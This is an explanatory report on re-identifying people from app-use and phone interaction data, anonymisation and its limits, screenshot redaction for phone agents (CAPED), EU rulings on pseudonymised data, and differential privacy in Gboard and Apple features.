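Tournier and de Montjoye report that some people doubted matching was much of a threat, because attackers would rarely have facts from the right period. Profiling attacks do not need such facts, because they compare habits instead of events. The attacker summarises each nameless record as a profile, such as how much of a person's activity happens in each place and at each hour of the week. The attacker then builds the same kind of profile for a known person from another period and looks for the closest match. To find out which habits stay stable and which change from week to week, the attacker trains the software on people whose records from two periods are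 already available.

Schmitt, Gieseler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Screen Time*, ran the closest test on interaction data. They used records from one sec, an iPhone app for people who want to use certain apps less, which logs each attempt to open those apps. They split each person's log into an earlier and a later half, and described each half by how the person's activity was divided between apps, how often they switched between apps, and when they were active. Then they tried to match each earlier half to the later half from the same person, separately for 243 Danish teenagers, 262 young Germans and 1,467 users around the world.

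Tournier and de Montjoye matched ten weeks of mobile network records to the five weeks that followed, using only the time of each call or text, to the nearest hour, and the phone mast that handled it. They also tried the method on online grocery orders.

Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, matched mobile customers by whom they called and texted. The paper uses "interaction data" to mean records of contact between people, which differs from this report's usage. Each person had a new code in every record, so the software relied on patterns such as how many people someone called and how often. One version used only the customer's own calls and texts, and another also used those of the customer's contacts.

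The table shows how often each method put the right person first, and how often a random guess would have been right. A random guess would be right 0.38% of the time in the German group of 262 people, and 0.07% of the time in the worldwide group of 1,467.

| Records | People | Right person first | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| App openings, Denmark | 243 | 22.2% | 0.41% |
| App openings, Germany | 262 | 21.8% | 0.38% |
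| App openings, worldwide | 1,467 | 15.3% | 0.07% |
| Own calls and texts | 43,606 | 14.7% | 0.002% |
| Own calls and texts, plus those of contacts | 43,606 | 52.4% | 0.002% |
| Grocery orders | 85,000 | 65.2% | 0.001% |
| Phone location | 500,000 | 79% | 0.0002% |

The software missed most people when matching them by their app openings, but it did about 57 times better than chance in the German group and more than 200 times better in the worldwide one. It had very little data to work with. One sec logs only the apps that a user has asked it to watch, which came to 3.5 per person in the worldwide group, and a full log of app use would probably reveal more. The software matched 13.7% of the Germans and 8.3% of the worldwide users from the times alone, without any app names.

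Some features of the test made matching easier. The second half of each log directly followed the first, and the right person was always among the candidates. The worldwide logs also recorded all times in the same time zone, so people in different parts of the world would have looked different even if they kept the same local hours. Still, the results contradict the judgement of an institution involved in the German study, which had decided that the study needed no formal ethics vote on the grounds that the same data were neither sensitive nor suitable for identifying anyone.

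Profiles go out of date slowly. In the location data, accuracy fell by 0.93 percentage points for each extra week between the two periods, or about eight points over nine weeks. For calls and texts, the version that included contacts was still right 24.3% of the time after 20 weeks. It did worse in weeks with a public holiday, when people break their routines. App use may be less stable than either. Sekara and colleagues found that people's app lists change steadily as they try new apps and drop old ones, but did not test how well old lists could be matched to new ones.

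The average success rate understates what an attacker can do, because the software also estimates how likely each match is to be correct. When Tournier and de Montjoye's software rated a match more than 95% likely to be correct, it was wrong only about 5% of the time. An attacker could act on those matches and ignore the rest. Blurring the locations did not help much. When the researchers moved each location by 600 metres on average, the software still identified 71% of people. Moving them by two kilometres, which would make the data much less useful, reduced this to 59%.

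In the study of calls and texts, most of the software's success in identifying customers came from the records of their contacts. Someone who is careful about their own data could therefore still be easy to find because of data about their friends.

### What happens in a larger crowd

Location data gave the best results in the table despite having by far the largest crowd, so the kind of data matters a lot. But for any one kind of data, a larger crowd makes matching harder because more people in it have similar data. A success rate from a few hundred volunteers therefore can't be applied directly to a country.

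*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) measures success by correctness, the share of people whom a method identifies correctly in a population of a given size. The calculation groups people who look the same to the attacker. Someone alone in a group has a 100% chance of being identified, someone in a group of two has a 50% chance, and so on. Correctness is the average of these chances. If two of four records look alike, the chances are 1, 1, ½ and ½, so correctness is 0.75. Unicity would be only 0.5, because it counts the two people who stand out and ignores lucky guesses about the other two.

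The chances within any group add up to 1, so correctness is the number of groups divided by the number of people. In the example, there are three groups and four people, so correctness is 3/4.

Rocher and colleagues worked out a formula for how correctness falls as the population grows. It has two adjustable numbers: the average amount of identifying information the attacker has, in bits, and a measure of how much of the population has rare combinations of facts. Someone who has measured correctness in small groups can fit the two numbers to those results and use them to estimate correctness in a much larger population.

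One example is a method that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. The formula predicts about 21% for a group of 10,000. Multiplying each percentage by the group size estimates how many distinct groups the attacker's facts divide people into, which gives 99, 800 and about 2,100. The facts can distinguish only a limited number of kinds of people, so once a crowd contains most of those kinds, nearly every newcomer looks like someone already in it. A study of only 100 people would therefore overstate how well the method works in larger groups.

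As the dataset grows, the share of people the attacker correctly identifies drops from 99% to 21%, but the number identified rises from 99 to about 2,100. Each person is therefore safer in the larger dataset, but a company that loses it exposes more people.

How fast correctness falls as the group grows depends mostly on the tail. Matching people by their writing style, or by their own calls and texts alone, works well in small groups but gets much worse above 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition is about as accurate in small groups, but its accuracy declines very slowly as the group grows. The formula predicts that one Google system could pick the right person out of everyone on Earth 62% of the time from a single photo. Counting bits can therefore mislead. According to Rocher and colleagues, even 40 bits could give anywhere from 45% to 99% correctness for the world's population, depending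 on the tail, although a popular rule holds that 33 bits are enough to identify anyone in the world.

The researchers checked the formula against 476 sets of measurements. When they used a tenth of a dataset to predict the result for the whole, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points for data such as lists of apps and shopping baskets, and 10.2 points for methods that rely on machine learning, such as face recognition. Using only a hundredth of the data raised the errors to about 10 and 18 points.

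For installed apps, Rocher and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew two of a person's apps, and the formula's predictions stayed close to the measured results as the dataset grew. They did not publish a forecast for a whole country, and they list app use among the methods that nobody has yet shown to work on large populations. Achara and colleagues had already tried to make such a forecast for all Android users with a simpler curve, but gave up. They fitted the curve to location data from 50,000 people, and when they tested it on the full million in that dataset, it was wrong by up to 60 percentage points. They concluded that their app data, which also covered about 50,000 people, were probably too limited for such a forecast.

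Sekara and colleagues found that four random apps singled out 21.8% of 3.5 million people, the largest group in which any study cited here has tested app lists directly. In a country of 80 million, the share would probably be lower. The larger population would give much less protection to someone who uses several very rare apps, because few of the extra people would have the same ones. Rocher and colleagues warn that even if correctness is only 5% on average, some people are still identifiable, and the average doesn't show who they are.

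Attackers can also narrow the group they have to search. Rocher and colleagues give the example of an anonymous comment, whose author is hard to find among all the internet users in a country but much easier to find among the known members of one forum. Similarly, an employer looking for one member of staff in a nameless dataset would have to search only a few hundred records if it could tell which ones came from phones at its office. In a group that size, even the sparse logs from the one sec app were enough to match about one person in five.

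## Can logs and screenshots be cleaned well enough to share?

A company that wants to share interaction data can first alter the records to make people harder to identify. Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) point out in their research review, *Anonymization*, that anonymised data typically falls outside data protection law, so a company can keep it forever, use it for anything and pass it to anyone without asking the people it came from. But every alteration also makes the data less useful, so the company has a reason to alter it too little.

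### Altering the records

The easiest change is to pseudonymise the records. Analysts lose almost nothing, because they rarely need to know who anyone is, but researchers and others can still identify people by matching the records with other data. In 2019 The New York Times found Donald Trump's tax figures in supposedly anonymous data that the US tax authority had published about top earners.

Companies can also make the entries vaguer. "Clinic's app, Tuesday, 9:14" might become "health app, Tuesday morning". A coworker who saw the woman in the earlier example open her clinic's app at 9:14 could then no longer search for that exact entry. Whether the vaguer entries are still useful depends on the question. Someone studying how late people use their phones can work with times rounded to the hour, but an engineer investigating a crash may need to know exactly which screen people were on before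 it happened.

People's habits still show up in less detailed data. Tournier and de Montjoye's software matched most people using times exact only to the hour, and Malmi and Weber could guess gender fairly well from app categories alone.

Dropping rare apps from a log removes the entries that most narrow down whose log it is. It also removes most apps, and much of what a researcher could learn about people with uncommon illnesses or interests. Combinations of the remaining popular apps can still single people out, as they did in the Shanghai data, which covered only popular apps.

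The best-known rule for how thoroughly to clean data is k-anonymity, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney proposed after finding the Massachusetts governor's health records. Each record must match at least k − 1 others in every fact an attacker might know. If k is five, someone who searches for a person's age, sex and postal code finds at least five records instead of one.

The company has to guess which facts attackers know, and the protection often fails if an attacker knows even one more. The guess may be reasonable for a hospital survey, but it is almost hopeless for app lists, because a coworker could have noticed any app on the phone.

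Trying to protect people from attackers who might know all their apps doesn't work either. Even if the data recorded only whether someone had used an app from each of the 48 categories in Google's store, there would be about 281 trillion possible combinations, and many people would probably have a unique one. The company would have to blur or delete most of the data to make everyone match someone else. Gadotti and colleagues cite a 2005 analysis which found that data becomes much less useful once an attacker might know 10 to 15 facts about each person, even if k is only two, and people in the Carat data had 42 apps on average.

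Data that follows the rule can also break it when combined with a second release. Suppose a company publishes records in groups of five people of the same age, with one health app shown for each person. Later it publishes the same records, now in groups of five people from the same district. A coworker who knows a woman's age and district looks up both of her groups. Her age group has apps for asthma, diabetes, migraine, pregnancy and sleep. Her district group has apps for back pain, diet, pregnancy, running and smoking. Only the pregnancy app is in both, so it must be hers, although each release met the rule on its own.

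Gadotti and colleagues see no reason to believe that altering individual records will ever protect people acceptably while keeping detailed modern data useful, and they report that most researchers have abandoned this approach. Companies still use it because analysts like having individual records, and because a company can claim k-anonymity for almost any dataset by assuming that attackers know only a few facts.

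### Publishing totals

A company can instead keep the records private and publish only totals, such as how many people opened a banking app in each hour of the day. The published data contains no individual records for an attacker to find, but outsiders can learn only what the company chose to count. Gadotti and colleagues consider totals much safer than records in practice, though not automatically anonymous.

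Group statistics can still expose individuals, especially in small groups. If a report shows that all six people in an office used a job-search app, everyone there learns that the others used it. Statistics can also be combined to work out details that none of them gives alone. If three people have an average age of 44 and a median age of 44, and the youngest is 30, then the other two must be 44 and 58.

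The US Census Bureau tested whether its own published statistics could be used to identify people. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, and its chief scientist said 6 billion were enough to rebuild individual records and identify at least 17% of the population. Critics replied that an attacker couldn't tell which of many possible reconstructions was right, or could guess just as well from general facts about the population. A group that included Census Bureau staff later described a second attack that was 95% accurate for the most vulnerable records.

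Totals can also reveal whether someone is in the group, which matters if the group is, for example, people who use an HIV app. The attacker checks whether the person's own data is closer to the published totals than to figures for the general population. Most of these attacks need a lot of information about other people, and they often get much weaker once a total covers more than a few thousand people. Hourly totals for a million customers are therefore a much smaller risk than the same totals for forty patients of one clinic.

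Some organisations use the patterns in their records to generate artificial records, and publish those instead. Analysts can then work with realistic records that don't belong to real people. Unusual people can still be at risk, because the artificial data may include a record that closely resembles theirs. Results from artificial data also may not hold in the real data. One comparison found that artificial data balanced privacy and usefulness no better than some older ways of altering records.

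### Answering questions without releasing records

A more flexible option is to keep the records on a server and let outsiders send it questions. Analysts can then ask things that nobody foresaw, but attackers can too.

Suppose a company's server holds each customer's date of birth, sex, postal code and apps, and refuses any question about fewer than five people. An attacker knows that only one customer in a certain postal code is a woman born on 3 May 1984. The attacker asks how many customers use a clinic's app and gets 5,204, then asks the same question leaving out women in that postal code born on that date and gets 5,203. The difference of one shows that the woman uses the app. The server allowed both questions because each covered thousands of people.

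Researchers call this a differencing attack, and it works on real systems. Gadotti and colleagues cite a study that found nine of 35 US state websites for querying public health data were vulnerable to it. Other researchers have used similar attacks on Facebook's ad-targeting system.

The company could check each new question against all the earlier ones, but for some kinds of question this would take a computer impossibly long. Refusing can also leak information if the server refuses only when the answer would expose someone. It helps more to make analysts log in and to record their questions, so that the company can spot an attack. The company can also add random noise to the answers, but an attacker may be able to remove the noise if it is badly designed. Researchers worked out how to do this with answers about Australian census data.

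Gadotti and colleagues conclude that no method is perfect and that the best approach is to set mathematical limits on what can leak and also try to break the protection before relying on it. Few companies that share app data have published the results of such attempts, so outsiders mostly have to trust that the data is anonymised.

### How software cleans a screenshot

A company can at least choose which columns of a usage log to blur, but a screenshot is a single picture, so software first has to find what is private in it.

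Most of the recent work on this concerns phone agents that run on a company's server and receive a new screenshot at every step. If someone asks an agent to send a beach photo to Bob, the agent has to see Bob's name and the photo. On the way it may also see other people's messages and the rest of the photo library. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, describe a system that is meant to run on the phone and clean each screenshot before the server receives it. It works like this:

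1. Before the agent starts, a small language model turns the instruction into a short list of what the task needs. "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp" becomes an app (WhatsApp), a subject (Bob) and a type (person). CAPED also replaces Bob's name with a placeholder, because the instruction itself can be private.
2. For each screenshot, CAPED checks which app is open and picks a default. It shows everything in settings and games. In photo galleries, maps, file managers and financial apps, it shows text but hides images. In messages, contacts and health apps, it hides both.
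3. Text-recognition software and a detector of buttons and images split the screenshot into pieces.
4. CAPED compares each hidden piece with the list. It shows text that names the subject or is close to it in meaning. For images, a vision model answers whether the picture shows the subject, or whether it is a button that the agent needs.
5. CAPED covers everything else with solid boxes. It replaces names in the visible text with the same placeholders as in the instruction, so that the agent can still tell which person on the screen is the right one.

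If the agent taps a covered piece, CAPED can ask the user to reveal it for that one action. This rarely happened in the tests, and when it did, the software approved the request automatically, so nobody knows yet how often real users would get these requests or how carefully they would answer them.

To measure what still leaked, Shen and colleagues planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks. In one task, the agent had to shop for sunglasses in an invented shop that also recommended pregnancy products. The researchers gave health, legal and financial facts three times the weight of shopping preferences. After each run, the AI model GPT-5.4 marked the planted facts visible in all the screenshots the agent had received. The researchers excluded any fact that the task required. They counted leaks only in runs where the agent completed the task, since software that hides everything would otherwise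 get a perfect privacy score.

| Version | Tasks fully completed, of 28 | Average task score, 0 to 1 | Planted facts still visible, by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw screenshots | 24 | 0.89 | 76.6% |
| Private text replaced, images untouched | 24 | 0.91 | 75.2% |
| CAPED without the list of what the task needs | 9 | 0.32 | 2.8% |
| CAPED without checks on individual pieces | 21 | 0.79 | 12.4% |
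| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.93 | 26.8% |

Replacing only the private text hardly helped, because most of the planted facts were still visible in pictures, product recommendations and other context. Without the list, CAPED leaked almost nothing, mainly because it hid so much that the agent usually failed. The full version cut leaks by about two thirds without making the agent worse at these tasks. The agent scored slightly higher with it than with raw screenshots, but this is probably chance, since the scores were the same on 23 of the 28 tasks.

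The average combines very different results for invented and real apps. CAPED cut leakage from 100% to 22% in the invented apps, but only from 43% to 35% in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. These figures are rough because each group had nine tasks, but the results from real apps are the better guide to what users would get. In a real inbox, the message the agent needs is mixed in with many unrelated ones.

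CAPED also leaks more when the user doesn't name a target. For a request like "find my latest receipt", it can't identify the receipt in advance, so it shows more of the app. It also assesses each screenshot separately, but a server could combine clues when the same face or place appears on several screens.

The same agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with CAPED. On AndroidWorld, a standard set of 116 phone tasks with no planted secrets, it completed 77 with raw screenshots and 64 with CAPED. Of the 19 tasks it failed only when CAPED was running, Shen and colleagues attributed seven to CAPED and the others to faults in the test setup or failures they could avoid in later reruns. CAPED rarely covered a button the agent needed. More often, the altered screenshot led the agent to take a different route, and it sometimes ran out of steps.

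Strong protection would probably hinder agents more than CAPED did on AndroidWorld. CAPED shows everything in apps that it doesn't recognise, and many of the AndroidWorld steps took place in such apps. Hiding their contents by default would be safer, but Shen and colleagues expect this to hide more of what agents need, and they haven't tested how much.

CAPED added 2.3 seconds per screenshot to the roughly 8 seconds the agent already needed, and another 5.7 seconds at the start of each task. A ten-step task would therefore take about half a minute longer. The researchers measured these times on a computer and a server and have not yet timed CAPED on a phone.

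### Publishing real screenshots

CAPED can choose what to show based on the user's task. A company or university that publishes screenshots for others to study has no single task to guide that choice, and almost anything in them might interest someone.

FingerTip 20K, the dataset of phone recordings from 95 people in China, shows how hard it is to check screenshots for private material. Yang and colleagues checked the recordings by hand, then had an AI model look for anything they had missed. The model examined only the first and last screenshots of each recording. Recordings average about 11 steps, so it skipped most of the screens.

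The published data keeps each person's recordings together in a numbered folder. Each recording has a time, to the second, and the kind of place the person was in. A profile gives the person's sex, age, occupation, city, marital status and brand of phone. With 95 people in the group, a friend who knows that someone took part could identify their folder from those details alone. The data also includes text files that list what was on each screen, so a name covered in a picture would still be readable unless someone also removed it from the matching file.

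Yang and colleagues warn that detailed traces of phone use can contain unique visual features that allow re-identification. A wallpaper, a profile picture or the arrangement of a home screen might identify someone. They recommend trying selective redaction, or replaying the tasks with artificial content, before anyone collects and shares such data on a large scale.

### When the law counts data as anonymous

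The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. Data counts as anonymous if identifying someone from it isn't reasonably likely, even if it is still possible. An explanatory passage in the law tells companies to consider the cost, the time and the available technology when judging this. Pseudonymised data isn't anonymous for a company that holds the key linking its codes to people. US state privacy laws make a similar exception for "de-identified" data, which each state defines slightly differently.

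In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in EDPS v SRB on what happens when a company that can identify the people in a dataset passes it to one that can't.

The case began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them. The SRB then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, agreed. A lower court later annulled the EDPS's decision.

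In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If the codes actually prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the SRB could identify the people who had commented, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court also held that a person's opinions are by their nature information about that person.

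The case concerned a law that applies only to EU bodies, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same words, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. An app maker that sends coded usage records to an analytics firm would therefore still have to tell its users about the firm. The GDPR would cover the firm's own handling of the records only if the firm could reasonably identify the users.

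A company could often identify people from detailed interaction data, especially if its code runs in many apps. A small research group with no other data would find this much harder, and might be free to treat the same records as anonymous. The court did not rule on app data, so companies have to judge for themselves whether their data is anonymous, and they benefit from deciding that it is.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that is meant to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another company can. This goes in the same direction as the court's ruling, but companies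 could rely on the principle more easily if it were part of the definition.

EU governments have not accepted this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position on October 21, 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The governments still have to agree a text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until then, the existing definition applies as the court interpreted it.

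## Can a company learn from many phones without collecting raw data?

Companies often want to know something about their users as a group, such as which emoji are popular or which word usually follows "see you". They can learn this without collecting everyone's raw records. Phones can add random errors to what they report, or train a shared model and send back only the changes to it. Apple and Google have used both methods. How well these methods protect people depends on a few settings that users rarely see and companies don't always publish.

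### A limit on what one person's data can change

In the earlier example, an attacker found out that a woman used a clinic's app by asking a server two questions and subtracting one answer, 5,203, from the other, 5,204. If the server had added a small random number to each answer, a difference of one would have revealed very little. Differential privacy is a way to measure how much protection these random numbers give.

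Suppose a company runs the same calculation on two datasets that are identical, except that only one of them includes the woman's data. The calculation is differentially private if, for every possible result,

probability of the result with her data ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without her data

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the company chooses. A small epsilon means that the results would look much the same whether or not she took part, so they reveal little about her. A large one allows them to reveal a lot. Many companies also set a second number, delta, which is roughly the chance that the limit fails. For its keyboard, Google sets delta at one in ten billion.

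The limit holds even against someone who has everyone else's data, so the company doesn't have to guess what an attacker knows, which it would have to do with k-anonymity.

But differential privacy doesn't stop a company from learning about groups and applying what it learns to individuals, including people whose data it never had. Software trained this way could still be good at guessing personal traits from the list of apps on someone's phone.

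### Noise added on the phone

Randomised response is the simplest differentially private method. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 10,000 customers use a clinic's app. Each phone sends the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer with probability 0.25. The phone of someone who uses the app is three times as likely to send "yes" as the phone of someone who doesn't, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

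If 2,000 customers have the app, about 1,500 of them send "yes". So do about 2,000 of the 8,000 who don't have it, for a total of 3,500, or 35% of all customers. The company knows how often phones send the wrong answer, so it can estimate the true share, p, from the share of "yes" answers, which should be 0.25 + 0.5p. Setting this equal to 0.35 gives p = 0.20, which matches the 2,000 in 10,000 who have the app.

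The estimate will typically be off by about 87 people. That hardly matters when 2,000 people have the app, but if only 50 had it, the company couldn't tell them from the noise. The method therefore needs many phones, and it works best for common answers.

When epsilon is small, a single "yes" proves little about the person who sent it. The table shows the effect of larger values for a trait that affects one person in a hundred.

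| Epsilon | How often the phone sends the true answer | Chance that someone who sends "yes" has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Repeated reports weaken the protection, because their epsilons add up. If each phone answers the same question every day for 30 days, with new random errors each time, the total is about 33. By then, someone who has the app will have sent about 22 or 23 "yes" answers, compared with seven or eight from someone who doesn't. Anyone who can link a phone's answers could go by the majority and be right more than 99% of the time. The phone could avoid this by randomising its answer once and repeating the result, but that only works if the truth doesn't change.

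Adding noise on the phone also makes the result much less accurate. If the company collected everyone's true answers and added noise only to the total, it could offer the same epsilon and typically be off by about one person instead of 87. Several of the systems below try to get closer to that accuracy without letting the company see the true answers.

### Training a keyboard on people's phones

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, uses a small language model to suggest the next word. Google trains it by federated learning, in which phones send changes to a shared model in place of the text people type. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how this works:

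1. Google trains a starting model on public web pages. The model consists of 2.4 to 6.4 million numbers that determine its predictions.
2. A server sends the model to at least 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi.
3. Each phone trains its copy on text that its owner has typed and works out how much each number in the model changed. This list of changes is the update.
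4. If the update is larger than a fixed limit, the phone scales it down. This is called clipping, and it stops any one phone from having too much influence.
5. The server adds up the updates, adds random noise and applies the result to the shared model.
6. The server repeats this with other phones, usually for about a thousand rounds or more. In most cases, a phone has to wait two to six days before it can take part again.

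In step 5, the server can also use secure aggregation, which lets it learn the sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. In the usual method, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones hold 4, 7 and 1. The first and second agree on 30, the first and third on 12, and the second and third on 25. They send 46, 2 and −36. These look random, but they add up to the correct total, 12, because the secret numbers cancel out.

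| Protection | What it hides | From whom | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the phone | The typed text | Google | Each phone's update |
| Secure aggregation | Each phone's update | Google | The sum of the updates |
| Clipping and noise | One phone's influence on the model | Anyone who gets the model, including other users | The sum before the noise, which Google can see |

Google added the noise itself, so the guarantee held only if Google added it correctly. Secure aggregation made training much slower, so only two of the more than twenty models that Xu and colleagues describe used it, those for English in the United States and Spanish in Spain. For the others, Google's server could have read individual updates.

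The noise had little effect on the quality of the suggestions. In the United States, people picked suggestions from the English model trained with noise 0.39% less often than those from an earlier model trained without it, though the newer model's predictions were 0.11% more accurate.

### How strong are the keyboard's guarantees?

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google launched its first keyboard model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022, for Spanish in Spain, with an epsilon of 8.9. By February 2024, Google had more than 30 such models, with epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69, according to *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024).

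The strength of the guarantee depends partly on how many phones can take part. The figure of 13.69 was for Portuguese in Portugal, where Google estimated that number at about 830,000. Brazil had about 16.6 million, and a later Brazilian model reached 0.994. With so many phones, Google could use more than 12,000 in each round and limit each one to two rounds. People whose language or region has few users therefore tend to get weaker protection. Size isn't the only factor, though. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) gives an epsilon of 11.58 for Spanish in Mexico, a much larger market than Portugal, and 4.84 for English.

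Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 10 "reasonable" for machine learning and 1 "strong", but these labels are conventions. An epsilon of 10 allows one person's data to make a result 22,000 times more likely, and it offered almost no protection in the table above. OpenDP, a project that keeps a registry of real-world uses, says there are few guidelines for choosing epsilon.

In Google's defence, epsilon limits what an attacker could learn in the worst case. In randomised response, each person's answer goes straight to the company, whereas a keyboard model mixes the typing of many people, so an attacker would probably learn far less than the limit allows. Xu and Zhang cite research in which attacks on such models revealed less than the guarantees allow. This is somewhat reassuring, but it only covers the attacks people have tried so far. An epsilon of 13 would give little protection against attacks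 nobody has thought of yet, unlike an epsilon of 1.

### How typed text can still leak

A phone calculates its update from the text, so someone who has the model and the update can test whether a particular sentence was part of that text. *DAGER* (2024) uses such a test to recover text from updates to large language models, and it reconstructed batches of up to 128 pieces of text almost perfectly. Training on the phone is therefore weak protection by itself if the company, or someone who breaks into its server, can read the updates.

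Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding individual updates, but their sum can also leak data. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), one participant who saw only the combined updates recovered other participants' sentences, all of them word for word. The paper mainly concerns organisations that jointly adapt a model to specialised private text. Gboard combines updates from thousands of phones and adds noise, which should make such an attack much harder.

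A dishonest company could also add fake phones to its own training. If 6,499 of the 6,500 phones in a round were fake, it could subtract their updates from the sum and be left with the one real update. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) notes that secure aggregation is open to this kind of attack, and that differential privacy protects against it. The noise that differential privacy adds has to come from somewhere the company can't interfere with, such as the phones.

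The finished model can also leak, because language models sometimes memorise text. Without protection, a keyboard might learn a door code from one person's messages and suggest it to a stranger. *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (2022) points out that attacks on a finished model usually recover only a small part of the training text, whereas attacks on updates aim to recover sentences from every batch. Clipping and noise limit what a model can memorise from one phone, but they give less protection to a secret that several people type. If five relatives text each other the same door code, the limit for the code is five times the epsilon for one phone.

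### What does the epsilon protect?

An epsilon applies to a specific unit of data, called the privacy unit. For Gboard's models, the unit is everything one device contributes to one training run. A person whose phone and tablet both take part gets a weaker guarantee, and so does someone whose phone helps to train several models. In France, Google trained one model to predict words, with an epsilon of about 9, and another to rank suggestions, with an epsilon of 7.31. A phone that took part in both could have a total of about 16 by simple addition, though more careful accounting would give a lower figure.

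*A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, shows that companies use very different units. The table includes some of its examples.

| What the company measures | Epsilon | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent in particular apps, on Windows | 1.67 | Six hours of one user's data |
| New words typed on Gboard | 0.32 | One word, with up to 60 words per user in 60 days |
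| Popular photo subjects at famous places, on iPhones | 1 | Not stated |
| Text that people select and copy, on Android | "In the hundreds" | Not stated |

The Windows figure is much lower than Gboard's 13.69, but it covers only six hours. Four such periods add up to 6.7 a day, which would come to about 200 a month. In Ted's simpler example, a system with an epsilon of 0.2 per day protects any single day better than one with an epsilon of 3 per month, but it protects the month less well because its epsilon adds up to 6 over 30 days.

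Apple announced in 2016 that it would add noise to some data on people's devices before collecting it, but it didn't say how much. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software to find out, in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each report had an epsilon of 1 or 2, in line with academic practice. But a device could send several reports a day, and for the four features Apple had announced, the daily total could reach 16. Any allowance a device didn't use carried over to later days, so after a month it could reach 480.

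These figures were the maximums the settings allowed. The actual maximum on Macs was 6 a day because one of the four features didn't yet work there. On iPhones it was 14. A test version of the next iPhone software raised the daily limit by at least 29. Apple could change the limit without telling anyone, and Tang and colleagues argued that people couldn't make an informed choice about taking part without knowing the figures.

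Apple published its settings for iOS 11 in its *Differential Privacy Overview*. Most reports had an epsilon of 4, and a phone could send one or two a day for each feature. A phone that sent every report allowed would reach a total epsilon of 38 a day, more than double the figure Tang and colleagues had criticised. But Apple says it attaches no identifier to the reports and doesn't store IP addresses. If so, it would find it hard to link reports from the same phone. That protection depends on how Apple handles the data after it arrives, which epsilon doesn't measure.

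### What Apple and Google do now

Apple has since found that relying on noise added by each phone is often too crude. When it wanted to know what people photograph at popular places, this method could detect only the strongest patterns, according to *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy*. Apple now uses lighter noise with secure aggregation. Each phone picks one place and subject at random, such as Central Park and "person", adds noise, and splits the result into two parts that are meaningless separately. Two servers each add up one part from 150,000 phones, and Apple combines the two sums. Only someone with the keys to both servers could see what any one phone sent.

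Apple uses related methods to improve its AI features, and explained two of them in 2025. To find popular requests for Genmoji, the custom emoji that its software draws from a description, Apple asks randomly chosen phones whether they have seen a certain phrase, and the phones sometimes answer at random. Apple can detect a phrase only if hundreds of people use it. To improve email summaries, Apple writes artificial emails and has phones report, with noise, which one is most like a few of the owner's recent emails, which stay on the phone. Apple's explanation gives no epsilon for either method, so outsiders can't tell how strong the privacy guarantee is. Both methods cover only people who have agreed to share device analytics, and Apple's privacy page of September 2026 says the same about its AI features in general.

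Google has changed its approach more radically. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system for Gboard in which phones upload the training data itself, in encrypted form. The servers use confidential computing, so the data is readable only inside a hardware-isolated area that is meant to keep Google out. Before uploading anything, the phone checks a public log that lists the exact programs allowed to use the data. The system trains the model and adds the noise inside the isolated area, and Google gets only the results.

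Outsiders can now check that the program adds noise, where before they had to trust that it did. Google can also plan the training better, because it no longer has to wait for phones to be available. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, each phone took part at most three times instead of eight. Google measures the guarantee on a related scale called zCDP. The value is 0.215 for the new English model and 0.641 for the previous one, which correspond to epsilons of roughly 4 and 7.5, judging by Google's conversions for earlier models. People typed as fast with the new model as with the old one, and training took three weeks instead of two months.

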